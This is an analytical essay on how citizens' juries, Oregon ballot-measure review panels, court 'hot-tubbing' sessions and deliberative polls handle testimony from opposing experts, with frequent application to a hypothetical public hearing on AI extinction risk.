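Roberts and Escobar attribute the difference mainly to who attended. Five Helensburgh recruits who wanted more wind farms did not turn up, which left few strong supporters on the jury. Groups of like-minded people tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarisation. The Helensburgh jurors questioned the witnesses for wind power much harder than those against it, and asked why wind farms needed a subsidy if they were so good.

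A comparison between two of the towns supports this explanation. Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same five people, yet only Helensburgh turned against wind farms, so the choice of witnesses can't explain the difference. But the towns differed in other ways. The facilitator in Helensburgh let the professor answer first more often than his opponent, and corrected this afterwards. Aberfeldy's jurors also had first-hand experience of a wind farm. One had ridden up the hill and her horse had frozen at the sight of a turbine, while others had noticed that local shops did well during construction. *Deliberative Quality and Expertise* (Roberts, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) treats reconciling technical expertise with such local knowledge as a central difficulty for these juries. In Aberfeldy, local knowledge probably made jurors slower to accept either side's story. Jurors considering AI extinction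 risk would have no comparable experience to check the witnesses against.

All three juries also became less favourable to wind energy on average. Greater diversity may explain why two of them moved only a little, but all three may have moved in the same direction simply because the opponents were more persuasive.

### Did advocates overstate, and did jurors discount them?

Paired advocates may exaggerate because they have to argue for one side, and jurors may then believe them less, even on points where they are right. The Scottish juries support parts of this concern. Both professors spoke loudly and passionately, and one called the payments that developers make to nearby communities "vile". The advocates in the last session were more restrained, and in Coldstream they finished with a handshake. But the organisers picked the professors because they already opposed wind power, so they might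 have spoken the same way if they had appeared as informants. A proper test of the role's effect would put the same expert in both roles.

Jurors discounted some testimony, but unevenly. In the first questionnaire, 75% said they trusted information from academics a lot, against 15% for industry. In the wind energy session, the academic was always the opponent and the industry representative always the supporter, so any extra trust in academics favoured the opponents. An evaluator in Helensburgh noted that one opponent's passion impressed jurors partly because it seemed unconnected to commercial interests. The organisers later regretted that two of the juries heard the case for wind farms only from trade bodies.

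At least two Helensburgh jurors told an observer that the professor had turned them from supporting wind power to opposing it. They admitted that his passion and easy-to-follow slides had swayed them, rather than the strength of his argument. Roberts and colleagues report, more reassuringly, that the jurors' questions and discussions tended to focus on facts rather than emotional reactions. Both can be true, because people may ask sensible factual questions and still be won over by the livelier speaker.

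One juror praised a supporter of wind farms for agreeing with some of his opponent's points, taking this as a sign that the advocate had considered both sides. Conceding a weak point may therefore make an advocate more credible on other points, at least with some listeners.

### The case for open advocacy

Paired advocates still have advantages. When a witness openly represents a trade body, jurors know what he stands to gain and can allow for it. An informant's leanings are harder to see, and the doubts about the opening witness suggest that calling someone neutral doesn't settle whether they are. Pairing also means that at least one person on the platform has the knowledge and the motive to object. Roberts and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that people feel freer to examine an issue for themselves once they learn that experts disagree about it.

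The format may also have helped keep the opponents involved. One witness had suspected a "stitch up" by the Scottish Government, and Scotland Against Spin's representatives had themselves asked for the second pair of advocates. Getting hostile parties into the same room is an achievement, given that the farmers in Minnesota refused a science court altogether.

But the advantages depend on advocates challenging each other. After Coldstream, the organisers had to tell witnesses that they were free to do so. The one visibly pro-wind juror in Helensburgh still complained that the pro-wind witnesses never challenged the other side, although one of those witnesses thought the question sessions had let witnesses correct each other. Jurors also can't tell whether a particular figure is right just from knowing whom a witness works for.

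### What other organisers do

*Experts and evidence in public decision making* (Roberts and Lightbody, 2017) compares ten projects on energy and the environment. Only three, including the Scottish juries project, clearly divided witnesses into supporters and opponents. The other two were a 2016 jury on fracking in Preston, in the north of England, and a review in Oregon at which campaign teams testified. The Preston jury heard one witness for each side, two on the context and one on the process. The ten were projects with public records, not a random sample, so they give only a rough idea of how common the practice is.

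Most of the others invited a range of specialists or interested groups. This can leave out disagreement altogether. At an English climate summit in 2007, speakers from government, business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia presented no opposing argument. In South Australia in 2016, by contrast, 50 jurors considering the nuclear industry chose their own witnesses from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry, and heard from 23. On one day, witnesses gave ten-minute talks in groups of four, and each group then answered questions for 45 minutes.

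Letting jurors choose witnesses reduces the organisers' power over the evidence, and Roberts and Lightbody found that people accepted invitations more often when jurors had chosen them. It also takes time, and jurors new to a subject may pick witnesses who share their existing views. In several projects, having witnesses answer questions as a panel helped jurors find out why the witnesses disagreed, and in one a neutral witness helped jurors understand what the advocates had said. The evidence for these alternatives is thin because only two of the nine other projects had published evaluations.

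## Rival campaigns before the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon voters can pass state laws by approving ballot measures, and the campaigns for and against a measure often run misleading advertisements. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters questions both campaigns for several days and then writes a one-page statement about the measure. The state prints this statement in the official pamphlet that it mails to voters before the election. Oregon's panellists had to write down which factual claims they accepted, whereas the Scottish jurors only had to agree on principles. The Oregon statements therefore show fairly directly what citizens come to believe after hearing paired advocates.

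### A week with two campaigns

Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, followed two 24-member panels that each met for five days in August 2012. One considered Measure 82, which would have allowed privately owned casinos to compete with those run by Native American tribes. The other considered Measure 85, which concerned a tax refund known as the kicker. When tax revenue exceeds the state's forecast by more than 2%, Oregon returns the excess to taxpayers. The measure proposed sending the corporate share to schools instead.

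The panellists spent Monday learning about the process and the measure. They also practised judging evidence, using an invented dispute about demolishing a historic courthouse, and listed the qualities of strong information, such as neutrality and relevance. The facilitators hung the lists on the walls for the rest of the week. On Tuesday each campaign presented its case and could rebut the other's, but the opponents of Measure 85 gave up their rebuttal for a longer opening.

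On Wednesday the panel heard from background experts, the witnesses closest to being informants. The organisers and the campaigns had drawn up a list of candidates, and the panellists chose from it based on what they still wanted to know. They could see each candidate's job, expertise, affiliations and any position on the measure. On Thursday the campaigns made their final presentations and the panel began drafting its key findings, each printed with the number of members who agreed with it. On Friday the panellists wrote the arguments for and against the measure, reviewed the whole page and held a press conference.

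Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250*, which governs ballot measures, a measure's sponsors name two people to speak for it, and a state commission names two to speak against it. The two sides get equal time unless most of the panel wants otherwise. Both campaigns may comment on the draft findings, but the panel decides what the final version says.

The organisers later shortened the process to save money. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) reports that the 2014 panels had 20 members and met for four days, and that the organisers dropped the background witnesses, though a few reviews still included a session with a neutral witness. As a result, panels depended almost entirely on the campaigns for expert evidence.

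The commission has been on hiatus since 2018, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *State Voters' Pamphlet Manual*, though the manual's 2026 edition still lists August deadlines for a panel's statement. Lack of money may be part of the reason. The law forbids reviews in any election year when the commission can't afford them, and it bars the commission from taking money from political committees, companies or unions. A bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission, but the law that created it is still in force. Organisers have also tried the format in four other American states, Finland and Switzerland. In *Unveiling the impact of a Citizens' Initiative Review statement*, Heimann and Kübler studied its effect on voters in the Swiss canton of Aargau.

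### How panellists decided what to believe

Rountree (2021), in *Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation*, listened to the full recordings of both 2012 panels while following the transcripts. He picked the five most prominent factual disputes in each and studied how the panellists tried to settle them. Among the qualities they had listed on Monday, the most important came to be whether they could verify a claim by tracing it directly to something definite, such as a document or a count. They didn't always check the claim themselves, and it was often enough that somebody could.

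This standard worked well on a claim by opponents of the casino measure, who told the panel that Oregon's agreements with its tribes prohibited private casinos. Panellists thought it would be serious for the state to break an agreement, and they kept asking for proof. One said, "I want to see it in writing." A state official eventually sent them one tribe's agreement. It released the tribe from running a community benefit fund if Oregon amended its constitution to allow casinos, but it contained no promise to keep private casinos out. The tribal advocates objected to this reading, but all 24 panellists endorsed a finding that the state's agreements with nine tribal governments do not prohibit private casinos.

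Ordinary voters had apparently caught a campaign overstating its case on a point of law. They may have generalised a little too quickly, since their finding covers nine agreements and Rountree mentions only one.

The same standard led the casino panel to drop an important comparison. A central dispute was whether private casinos would bring in enough money to replace what the state lottery lost on its own gambling machines. The lottery gets about 65 cents of every dollar of revenue from those machines, and would have got 25 cents from a private casino. During the drafting, one panellist raised the idea of adding that a casino would have to earn 2.5 times as much as the machines to replace the lost revenue. But the panellist worried that this assumed gamblers would simply switch from one to the other, and that it brought in "economic theory". The panel printed both figures without the comparison.

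The panel was too cautious. If the machines earn a dollar less, the lottery loses 65 cents, and a casino that contributes 25 cents of each dollar must earn $2.60 to replace it, however many gamblers switch. Predicting how much the machines would lose or the casinos would earn does require a theory. But the panel left out the arithmetic along with the prediction, so voters got two figures and no explanation of why they mattered.

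Panellists were even warier of forecasts. Each campaign had brought an economist, and the two projected very different revenues. One panellist asked which numbers were reliable, and another called them "a scientific wild-assed guess". The draft findings had stated that private casinos *would* reduce the tribal casinos' revenue. The panel voted to change *would* to *could*, over the objections of a tribal casino's advocates, because nobody had evidence for the stronger claim.

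Panellists cared less about a witness's motives than one might expect, especially given that jurors in the Scottish juries trusted academics much more than industry. When the kicker panel considered calling a witness from a teachers' organisation, members agreed that she was probably biased but wanted her anyway because she knew about school finances. Casino panellists also complained that a former police chief was biased, but they mainly objected that she hadn't backed up her claims about crime.

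Rountree thinks the rival campaigns helped to raise the standard, since a statistic is less impressive when the other side has one too. That is plausible and fits the theory that opposed parties expose each other's weak evidence, but he had no panel without advocates for comparison. Panellists could also accept a claim because it had a source, without checking it. Kicker panellists defended a claim that the measure wouldn't affect businesses by saying that it came from a reputable institute, and one said that having a source made it "factual". A version of the claim went into the statement with the support of 18 members. To check the claim, someone would still have to look at how the institute reached it.

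### What the panels put in writing

Knobloch and colleagues checked the two 2012 statements and found support for every key finding in the evidence presented to the panel or in the text of the measure. Their only real complaint was a badly worded sentence in the arguments against casinos. Gastil and colleagues looked at all nine reviews from 2010 to 2014, judged most claims accurate and verifiable, and found one minor error in each of a few statements. These are good results, though John Gastil, who led much of this research, also came up with the idea of using citizens' juries for ballot measures. Checking findings against what the panel heard also can't show what the witnesses left out.

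The casino panel's first finding, which 22 members agreed on, was that economists disagree about the long-term economic impact of private casinos. This was accurate, since the panel had heard two economists disagree. But each campaign had brought its own economist, and a campaign can nearly always find one who supports it. A voter couldn't tell from the finding whether economists were evenly divided or one of the two was an outlier.

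In 2014, panels reviewed measures on genetically modified crops, a subject on which expert opinion was more lopsided. The statements collected in Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) show how two of these panels handled the imbalance. One, in Jackson County, Oregon, considered a ban on growing some of these crops. Its key findings each needed the support of a large majority of members. One finding was that most mainstream science supports the safety and value of the modified crops and food already on sale. The panel added that mainstream science supports neither blanket acceptance nor blanket rejection. The water jury in the earlier example needed this kind of information about its specialists.

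The panel on Measure 92, a proposal to label genetically modified food in Oregon, left the view of most scientists out of its key findings. The nine members who supported labelling wrote that a consumer organisation and a medical organisation still had questions about long-term health effects. The eleven opponents wrote about costs and confusing labels and didn't address safety, so voters who read the whole page would not have learned what most scientists thought.

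The panel may have thought safety was irrelevant, because supporters insisted that the label was not a warning. But once their statement raised health effects, readers needed to know how common those doubts were. CU News Corps' *Prop 105 misleads on health, safety of genetically modified food* (2014) found a similar problem in Colorado, where the text of a labelling measure contained several claims that conflicted with the scientific consensus.

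Campaign language also got into the findings. The Jackson County panel wrote of modified pollen "trespassing" on traditional farms, and the Measure 92 panel listed as a finding that shops selling genetically modified salmon should label it. The science court's judges would have struck out the salmon statement because it expresses a policy preference. Nobody had that job on the Oregon panels, although the opposing campaign could object to a draft.

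A panel in Phoenix, Arizona, handled two contradictory forecasts better. Its findings on a measure to change city workers' pensions included one estimate that the measure would cost taxpayers $350 million and another that it would save them up to $500 million. The panel explained that the first estimate came from a review that expected legal challenges to all but one section of the measure, while the second was based on the whole measure. A careful reader could work out that much of the disagreement probably depended on what would survive in court. The panel didn't say so outright, but it came much closer to explaining why the estimates differed than if it had only reported that economists disagree.

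### What voters learned from the statements

In 2012 Knobloch and colleagues tested how much voters learned from the panel's statement on the kicker measure. They divided 400 Oregon voters who had not yet voted or seen the statement among four groups. One group read the statement, one read the campaigns' paid arguments, one read the official explanation and financial estimate, and one read nothing extra. Everyone then answered ten factual questions. Those who read the statement did better than those who read nothing extra on nine of the ten questions, and on average answered about twice as many correctly.

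That was an unusually large gain. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 voters and 82 true-or-false claims. Researchers randomly assigned what voters read, then scored each answer from −2 for a confident mistake to +2 for a confident correct answer. Voters who had not seen a review's statement answered 44% of the questions correctly. The paper reports about 60% for voters who had seen one, but elsewhere gives the improvement as only about 10 percentage points. On the −2 to +2 scale, the average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small.

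The statements also informed voters better than the official voter guides did. Voters who read only a statement got 50% of answers right, compared with 44% for those who read only the guide. Adding a statement to the guide raised the share of correct answers from 49% to about 60%. Democrats and Republicans gained by similar amounts, so readers don't seem to have learned only the facts that suited their party.

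The gain was concentrated in some of the claims. Of the 69 claims with enough respondents to analyse separately, 33 showed a clear improvement, 33 showed no clear change and three showed a clear decline. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the improvements and none of the declines remained significant.

These experiments are good evidence that a page written by citizens can teach other citizens. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of paired advocates, because no group read a page by a panel that had heard only informants. Gastil and colleagues also don't report whether readers could say how experts were divided. A voter could correctly answer questions about what Measure 92 required of food producers without knowing what most scientists think about genetically engineered food.

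The effect on votes is harder to establish. In 2010 a panel voted 21 to 3 against Measure 73, which lengthened prison sentences for some repeat offenders. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which reading the panel's statement changed voters' knowledge of the measure, their priorities and how they planned to vote. In the later pooled analysis, however, Measure 73 was the only one of the 13 measures with no overall gain in knowledge. According to the 2010 evaluation, the statement probably reduced support for the measure, but it still passed with 57% of the vote.

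In four of the seven reviews from 2010 to 2014 in which the panel took a vote, the electorate later voted the same way. This is weak evidence that the panels' statements influenced voters, since people can reach the same conclusion without reading a statement, and only 36% of Oregon voters read one in 2014. The statement most likely to have decided a vote was the one on Measure 92, which the panel opposed by 11 to 9 and voters rejected by about one percentage point. If it did decide the vote, the omission of the scientific majority's view probably wasn't the reason, because a sentence on the safety of modified food would most likely have helped the side that won.

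### Forecasts that nobody can check in a week

A claim that AI will cause human extinction would do badly under the Oregon panels' standard, because no official can provide a document that settles it and there is nothing to count. Following the casino panel's example, citizens would probably write that experts disagree and that AI *could* cause extinction.

But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both accept that sentence. In the casino case, changing *would* to *could* removed a claim that the panel couldn't support. The same change in a statement about AI extinction would remove most of what the experts disagree about, which is how likely extinction is.

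Whether this favours one side depends on which side has the burden of proof. One casino panellist argued against a finding that casinos increase problem gambling because a doctor who testified knew of no research showing it. He didn't persuade the whole panel, but his reasoning would put the burden on whoever predicts harm. Applied to AI, it would help those who want development to continue without new restrictions, since an unprecedented event has no earlier cases to study. The panel could instead ask developers to show that their future systems will be safe, but developers couldn't prove that in a week either.

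Even the softer wording could help those who warn of extinction. A juror who thinks any real chance of extinction is unacceptable might read *could* as support for a ban. Another might read it as an admission that nobody has any evidence. The standard probably favours supporters of the status quo, because people who propose a restriction usually have to make the case for it. That advantage would be larger if the costs of the restriction were quantified and the risk wasn't. The casino panel printed a projection of about 2,000 jobs, qualified with *may*, although nobody could verify those jobs in advance either.

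Rountree suggests that panels could settle more disputes if they set the burden of proof more clearly. For AI, they could do this before the first witness speaks, perhaps by asking each juror how likely extinction would have to be to justify a costly precaution. One juror might answer 1% and another 30%, and it would help both to know that they need the testimony to establish different levels of risk.

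In a week, citizens can also check what probability each expert gives, whether the experts accept the same test results, and which assumption one makes and the other rejects. They might report that one witness puts the probability of extinction at 50% because she expects developers to lose control of advanced systems, while the other puts it at 1% because he expects developers to notice problems in time and switch the systems off. The panel would still have no way to check which witness was right about the developers.

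## Rival experts answering the same questions: court sessions and deliberative polls

The Oregon casino panel could say little about long-term economic effects except that economists disagree, and judges often have the same trouble. In a traditional civil trial, lawyers question each expert separately, and opposing experts may testify weeks apart on slightly different points. Australians began experimenting in the 1970s with joint sessions, known as concurrent evidence and often called "hot-tubbing" by lawyers. English courts formally adopted the practice in 2013.

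Rival experts also answer the same questions at a deliberative poll, where researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue and question a panel of experts. The main difference is that the citizens write the questions in a poll, while in court the agenda comes largely from the experts' own account of where they disagree.

### How concurrent evidence works

Australian judges adopted concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, largely because they thought expert witnesses had come to favor whichever side paid them. Edmond (2009), in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, describes the reform and doubts many of its supporters' claims. Procedures vary, but before testifying the experts usually write separate reports, meet without lawyers, and produce a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

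In 2005 the Melbourne and Sydney zoos wanted to import eight Asian elephants, and the case went to Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Garry Downes, the tribunal's president, heard the case, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) published his account. Sixteen experts on animal behaviour wrote long reports. Some had spent their careers in zoos and others in the wild, and a lawyer in the case called their views highly polarised. The tribunal asked them to meet and write down where they agreed and disagreed. At the hearing, up to four of them testified at a time. Each outlined their evidence on the disputed points, then they could question one another, and the lawyers asked their questions last. All sixteen finished testifying within four hearing days.

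Two of these experts were in different parts of Britain and could talk only by telephone. One was head of wildlife at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and the other directed an association of zoos. Without lawyers to guide them, they produced a list several pages long. The RSPCA's expert began his testimony by explaining that both of them wanted better conditions for captive elephants and knew the uses and limits of the main reports on the subject. If they had given separate speeches, a listener might have concluded that only one of them cared about elephants. They disagreed about the benefits of breeding and importing elephants, and about whether to breed them younger than they would breed in the wild.

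The English rule gives the judge a larger role. *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Jackson, 2016), a lecture by an appeal judge who brought the procedure to England, describes the steps. The judge takes one disputed issue at a time and asks each expert for a view, then may invite the other expert to comment or ask questions. Lawyers can follow up, but they shouldn't repeat what the experts have already covered. Finally, the judge may summarise each expert's position and ask whether the summary is right. A citizens' hearing could easily copy this last step, which would catch some misunderstandings while the experts are still there to correct them.

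### Why the joint statement may matter more than the session

In a Western Australian case about farmland, the tribunal asked two experts to confer during the hearing. They agreed on everything about what the land could be used for and drew a plan of its productive areas together, which left little for a joint session to do. Experts who still disagree must explain why in a written joint statement, and each can object if the other misdescribes the dispute. The science court's list of agreed and disputed claims didn't require reasons. David Grant, an English judge, calls the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case".

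The joint statement may therefore account for some of the success that Australian judges credit to the session. The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), a review by an official advisory body, notes that Australian judges typically order a joint statement when they use concurrent evidence but do not routinely order one otherwise. So when an Australian hearing goes well, it is hard to tell which of the two helped. English courts already made experts meet and write a joint statement before adopting the session, so English experience is a better guide to what the session adds.

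The meeting has its own risks because nobody else sees what happens there. Edmond points out that three neurosurgeons, for example, may share an interest in settling a negligence case quietly. If they agree, they avoid most of the cross-examination and still get paid, and the lawyers will find it hard to reopen the point. One expert told him that they always offered to write the joint report and that the other side always accepted, which meant "you take control of the whole process". In one planning case, the experts couldn't agree on what they had said at their meetings. A neutral note-taker would prevent that kind of dispute, and might also help keep one expert from controlling the report.

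### What the evaluations measured

Supporters of concurrent evidence cite big cases in which it saved a lot of time. For example, a dispute over the boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region took five weeks instead of an estimated six months. These savings are relative to guesses about how long the ordinary procedure would have taken, but they are large enough that some of the effect is probably real.

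The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) also studied its more routine work. It considered close to 200 cases for concurrent evidence and used it in almost 50, all but one of them claims by injured workers or veterans that involved medical evidence. Downes reported that the tribunal's decision-making had benefited significantly, that tribunal members, lawyers and experts were generally satisfied, and that most hearings did not take longer, a much more modest claim about time than the one from the big cases. Because the tribunal had picked the cases it thought suitable, the results are weak evidence about how the method would work in the rest.

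England tested concurrent evidence in Manchester from 2010, in cases where both sides consented. Most of these cases settled before trial. New Law Journal's *Hot Tub Trial* (2012) reports that the interim evaluation rested on a small number of questionnaires from three completed cases. HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012) reports that the evaluation still recommended letting judges order concurrent evidence whether or not the parties agreed. Genn, who evaluated the pilot, finds in *Manchester ‘hot-tubbing’ pilot* that the main benefits were efficiency and making it easier for judges to compare the experts' views.

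The Civil Justice Council's review surveyed judges, lawyers and expert witnesses, and asked those who had used concurrent evidence whether it did better than other methods in four respects.

| Better than other methods at | Judges (6) | Lawyers (32) | Experts (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the court settle disputed expert issues | 6 | 94% | 71% |
| Improving the quality of expert evidence | 5 | 84% | 59% |
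| Saving hearing time | 6 | 56% | 73% |
| Saving the parties money | 2 | 28% | 45% |

The numbers are favourable, but they come from people who chose to answer a survey about hot-tubbing. Most of the lawyers also knew the procedure from arbitration, where the parties hire a private decision-maker who may be a specialist in the subject.

More surprisingly, many of the sessions people rated in the survey lacked the features that are supposed to make the format work, or added the old procedure of cross-examination. Only 61% of the experts said the court had asked them exactly the same questions as their opponent, and only 31% said the judge had invited them to question the opponent directly. And 28% reported that lawyers on both sides had carried out a full cross-examination afterwards.

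The judges who promoted concurrent evidence in Australia also claimed that experts become less partisan when they sit next to a respected colleague. The experts were almost evenly split, with 44% thinking that they gave evidence more neutrally in a joint session and 42% thinking they didn't. Edmond, who conducted more than fifty interviews in New South Wales, also found little support for the claim. Experts generally liked the procedure, but some liked it because they could publicly expose opponents they considered incompetent. Lawyers tended to dislike it.

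Nearly everyone who has to follow these disputes agrees that concurrent evidence makes them easier to follow, which is fairly good evidence that it does. None of these evaluations compared the judges' decisions with a known right answer, so it is still unknown whether concurrent evidence leads to more accurate decisions.

### Dominant speakers, easy agreement and unprepared judges

The most common complaint is that the more confident expert wins. One expert in the English survey said, "He who dominates wins." Another, who knew his opponent, noticed himself becoming more vocal and his opponent less so. A lawyer saw an expert defer to a more senior colleague. Peter McClellan, the Australian judge who has promoted the procedure most, however, reports that shy witnesses relax once the discussion starts.

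Both can happen, and it probably depends on the chair. The Civil Justice Council advises judges to check that the experts are of similar standing, give each an equal chance to speak, and alternate who answers first. But 61% of the experts in its survey said the court had not alternated. One medical expert testifying against two others always had to speak first and couldn't reply to them until he interrupted and asked the judge for permission. Chairing also gets harder with more experts. A lawyer who had seen seven experts share a session thought it worked less well than a session with two.

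Another worry is that experts will drift towards each other because open disagreement with a colleague is uncomfortable. One lawyer thought joint sessions tend to produce a middle ground, when one of the experts might simply be right. But in plenty of cases the experts did not converge. In one, the judge complained that the session had "degenerated into an interdisciplinary brawl". In another, about whether a doctor's failure to order a heart test had led to a patient's brain damage, the cardiologists were courteous throughout and still disagreed on the critical issues. Edmond thinks lawyers may respond to the procedure by hiring experts who can be relied on to concede nothing, which would make them less likely to converge.

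False agreement is less of a risk in citizens' hearings, since the experts don't have to settle anything. Organisers could also ask each expert to write down answers to the main questions beforehand. If an expert's estimate then moved from 50% to 20% during the session, the chair could ask what had changed their mind.

The objection that matters most for citizens is that the procedure requires a lot of preparation. David Waksman, the judge who ran the Manchester pilot, writes in an appendix to Jackson's lecture that the procedure won't work unless the judge is "completely on top of the expert issues" before the trial. The medical expert who had to interrupt complained that the judge's questions sometimes missed the clinical point. Jackson replies that judges have to master the evidence eventually, so they may as well do it before the experts arrive.

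That is a good reply for judges, but it doesn't help a citizens' jury. Australia had mostly abolished civil juries by the late 1980s, so the listener in nearly all of these cases was a professional who had read the reports, could interrupt and had to write reasons for the decision. The evaluations are evidence of how such people cope with two experts at once. The STEPS Centre notes that public hearings and inquiries use the method too. But a panel of citizens would need a chair who had read the reports on their behalf. They might also need what the Civil Justice Council calls a "teach-in", a session before the testimony in which an independent expert, or the rival experts themselves, explain the technical background.

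Waksman found the joint session unsuitable when a party wanted to attack an expert's competence, independence or honesty. Lawyers still needed ordinary cross-examination for that. Such challenges could easily come up in a hearing on AI, where some of the best-informed witnesses work for the companies that build the systems. Jurors who want to ask such a witness about owning shares in the company should probably do so before or after the joint session.

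### When citizens write the questions

James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if people had time to learn about an issue and discuss it. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material and talk in moderated small groups. Each group agrees on questions for a plenary session, where a panel of experts with different views answers them. Participants then retake the survey. They don't have to reach a joint conclusion, so a shy person's change of mind counts as much in the survey results as anyone else's.

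Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues used the method in Norway in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT (*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, 2024). They asked about three decisions in which the government might use AI: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. The groups discussed the subject and voted on which questions to send to the plenary, where a moderator from the research team put the most popular ones to the experts. The groups then repeated this with new discussion points.

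The study had 118 participants and a control group of 89 people who answered the same surveys without taking part. On a scale from 1 (very strongly opposed) to 7 (very strongly in favour), participants' average support for using AI rose from 4.3 to 5.2 for settling refugees and by about the same amount for the sick-leave meetings. For parole it rose from 3.6 to 4.5, which took the group from mild opposition to mild support. The control group's averages moved by less than 0.1 on all three. Participants' average rating of their own knowledge of AI also rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's hardly changed.

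The control group makes this much better evidence than the before-and-after figures from the Scottish juries, because it shows that the event changed people's minds. But the event included reading, discussion and the expert panel, and the study can't separate their effects. To measure the panel's effect, researchers would need another group that read and discussed the same material without the panel. The participants also weren't quite typical. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 24,000 people in the random sample took part in the study, and 61% of those who did had higher education, against 37% of the full sample.

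A larger poll had a similar result. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a forum on AI chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta, which makes chatbots. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group in each country. The participants met online in groups of ten and sent questions to what Fishkin calls "panels of competing experts". They discussed proposals such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether to let people use them for romantic relationships. They came away with a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about it.

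Participants may have become more supportive of AI because these panels were tilted in its favour, or because the uses they learned about were less alarming than they had imagined. A change in average support doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether participants understood what the experts disagreed about. Someone could still find out for the Norwegian poll, because Arnesen and colleagues offer anonymised transcripts of the group discussions and plenary sessions on request.

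### What two answers to one question reveal

Downes lists several reasons why honest experts disagree. The question may be unsettled in their field, or they may belong to different schools of thought. Their careers may have given them different experience, as with the elephants. They may assume different facts about the case, or agree on all the facts and still draw different conclusions.

Different kinds of disagreement can sound alike when experts give separate speeches, but asking both experts the same question can show which kind it is. Suppose one doctor blames a man's bad back on a fall at work and another blames his age. The judge could ask both what the man told them about the fall. If their accounts differ, the dispute may be about what happened that day, which a layperson can judge as well as a doctor. If their accounts match, the dispute is medical.

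Asking both experts the same question also makes evasion easier to spot, but only if someone follows up. The Aberfeldy witness who was asked about health talked about fires and falling turbines instead. Under the English procedure, a judge could then have asked him what he made of the complaints about sleep. A moderator who only reads out the citizens' questions will lose much of this benefit.

Citizens who write their own questions ask about what matters to them, but they may not know where the experts disagree. They could easily use one of their few questions on something the whole panel accepts. Organisers could prevent much of this by giving them the experts' joint statement before they start writing.

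The same approach would work for AI extinction risk. If one expert puts the risk at 50% and another at 1%, the chair could ask both to assume that developers can always switch off a dangerous system, and then to estimate the risk again. If the 50% fell to 2%, the jurors would have found a crux. If it fell only to 40%, they would know to look for the main source of disagreement elsewhere, perhaps in the risk of people using AI to build weapons. AI experts and forecasters later spent eight weeks on joint work of this kind, but a hearing would have time for only a few such questions.

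A joint session doesn't by itself show how many experts are on each side. Downes recalls a retired judge's story about two experts who looked at the same X-ray of a patient's lungs. One thought it obvious that a surgeon had left a radioactive substance inside, and the other saw only normal variation. Someone who heard both would learn that the answer wasn't obvious, but not whether 95 radiologists in 100 would have agreed with one of them. Courts may make the balance of expert opinion harder to see, because the Civil Justice Council's guidance treats unequal numbers of experts as possibly unfair to the smaller side.

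Judges can also be drawn to qualities that have little to do with an opinion's support among experts. In the heart-test case, a general practitioner impressed McClellan by making reasonable concessions, much as a wind-farm supporter had impressed one Scottish juror. Edmond objects that a willingness to concede points doesn't show how much support an opinion has in the medical literature. A chair could ask both experts to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree with them. If their estimates were far apart, the organisers could check them against a survey.

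## Whether lay listeners judge better after hearing both sides: theory and experiments

Trials and citizens' hearings are both based on the belief that opposing speakers bring out more of the truth than a single speaker does. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica trace this belief to a long tradition in political and legal thought that also produced arguments for a free press. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when the belief should be true. Psychologists have tested it on people playing jurors, and AI researchers have recently tested it with chatbots as the opposing experts.

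### Why opposition ought to work

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a listener can depend on people with a stake in the decision. In their model, a speaker can withhold a fact but can't lie about it, because the listener can check whatever the speaker says.

In the earlier example of the town and the mineral, ten studies have looked for kidney damage in babies. Seven found none and three found some. The council will add the mineral only if at least eight of the ten found no damage. The dentist and the toxicologist both know all ten studies. Either can leave one out, but neither can invent one.

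If the council hears only the dentist, she presents the seven reassuring studies. A naive council sees no sign of harm and votes yes. If it also hears the toxicologist, he presents the other three. The council now sees that seven of the ten studies are reassuring and votes no, as it should. It didn't need to know that the dentist was withholding studies, or even that she had a reason to, because the toxicologist had a reason to reveal them.

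A shrewder council might not need the toxicologist. If it knows that ten studies exist and that the dentist wants a yes, and she brings only seven, it can infer that the other three hurt her case. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is this well informed and suspicious. When the listener is neither, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This last case is the relevant one for a citizens' jury, whose members usually know little about the subject or the witnesses' motives.

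The result depends on several conditions, and real hearings break all of them to some degree.

First, somebody has to gain from revealing each fact. Suppose an eleventh study shows that free toothpaste would protect the town's teeth just as well. The dentist wants the mineral, and the toxicologist has applied for a grant to study it, so neither mentions toothpaste. On AI, a researcher at a company that sells advanced systems and a campaigner who fears them may both expect the systems to become extremely powerful, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. Neither gains much from evidence that the systems won't. If they were the only two witnesses, listeners might never hear that evidence, even if neither witness said anything false.

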